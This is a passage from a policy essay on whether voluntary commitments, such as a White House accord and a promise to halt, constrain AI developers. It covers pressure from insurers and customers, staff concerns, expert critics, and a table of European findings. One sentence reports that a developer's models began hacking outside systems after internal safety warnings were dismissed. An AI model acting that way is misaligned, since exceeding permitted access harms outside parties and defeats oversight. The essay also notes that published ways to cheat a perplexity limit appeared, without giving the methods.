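The argument is convincing about where laws come from, but weaker on whether companies behave differently before those laws arrive. As evidence of influence, Pasqua mentions that an OECD database lists more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives in line with the organisation's principles, but that count doesn't measure how companies behave. He accepts that companies may ignore voluntary rules when commercial pressure is strong. AI developers have also used the flexibility of voluntary rules both to extend their safety frameworks and to weaken them.

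The American legal scholars Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, two of the best-known defenders of soft law for AI, argue that others can enforce it indirectly. For example, an insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, and a customer or government can refuse to buy from it.

Pressure from customers could work well for promises about security or reliability, because a bank that buys an AI model wants proof that it is safe to use. It would probably do less for the promise to halt. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, including people who never bought the model, so no single customer has much reason to pay more to prevent it. Governments are better placed to ask for that promise, since they are large customers and also answer for public safety.

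### Few signatories, worried staff and expert critics

Only six companies signed the White House accord, while the EU's recommendations go to 27 governments. The smaller number makes it easier for outsiders to follow each signatory closely, and harder for a company to assume that its own breach won't affect whether lawmakers act. But a small group is useful only if it includes the companies that matter, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

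AI developers also employ many people who worry about what they are building. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff's July 2026 statement on slowing AI already had 1,134 signatures when it appeared. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their employers have reason to listen. But staff may know about a danger early without having the power to stop it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

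Finally, expert outsiders scrutinise AI commitments quickly. Larsen and colleagues published ways to cheat on a perplexity limit ten days after Pachocki proposed it, and before any company had adopted one. Such criticism can help developers write a better rule, but it cannot make them adopt it.

| European finding | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories usually keep cheap promises | Yes | The company cases show it without any help from the evidence on governments |
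| Signatories rarely accept a large loss just because of a promise | Yes, probably more strongly | A developer that slows down may lose its position for good |
| Companies prepare early for a firm law | Partly | EU and state laws have this effect, but a US federal law is uncertain |
| Companies drop optional promises before they gain legal weight | Yes | AI developers can withdraw a promise just as easily |
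| An exact target makes failure obvious | Not yet | Risk has no agreed unit, and perplexity covers only pretraining |
| Competitors can give up an advantage together | Only with law behind them | Developers care about one another's restraint but have no counterpart to state aid rules |
| Lawmakers can correct a failed promise later | Not for the promise to halt | A catastrophe could come first |
| Governments' compliance rates | No | The percentages reflect what the EU asked of governments and how it graded them |
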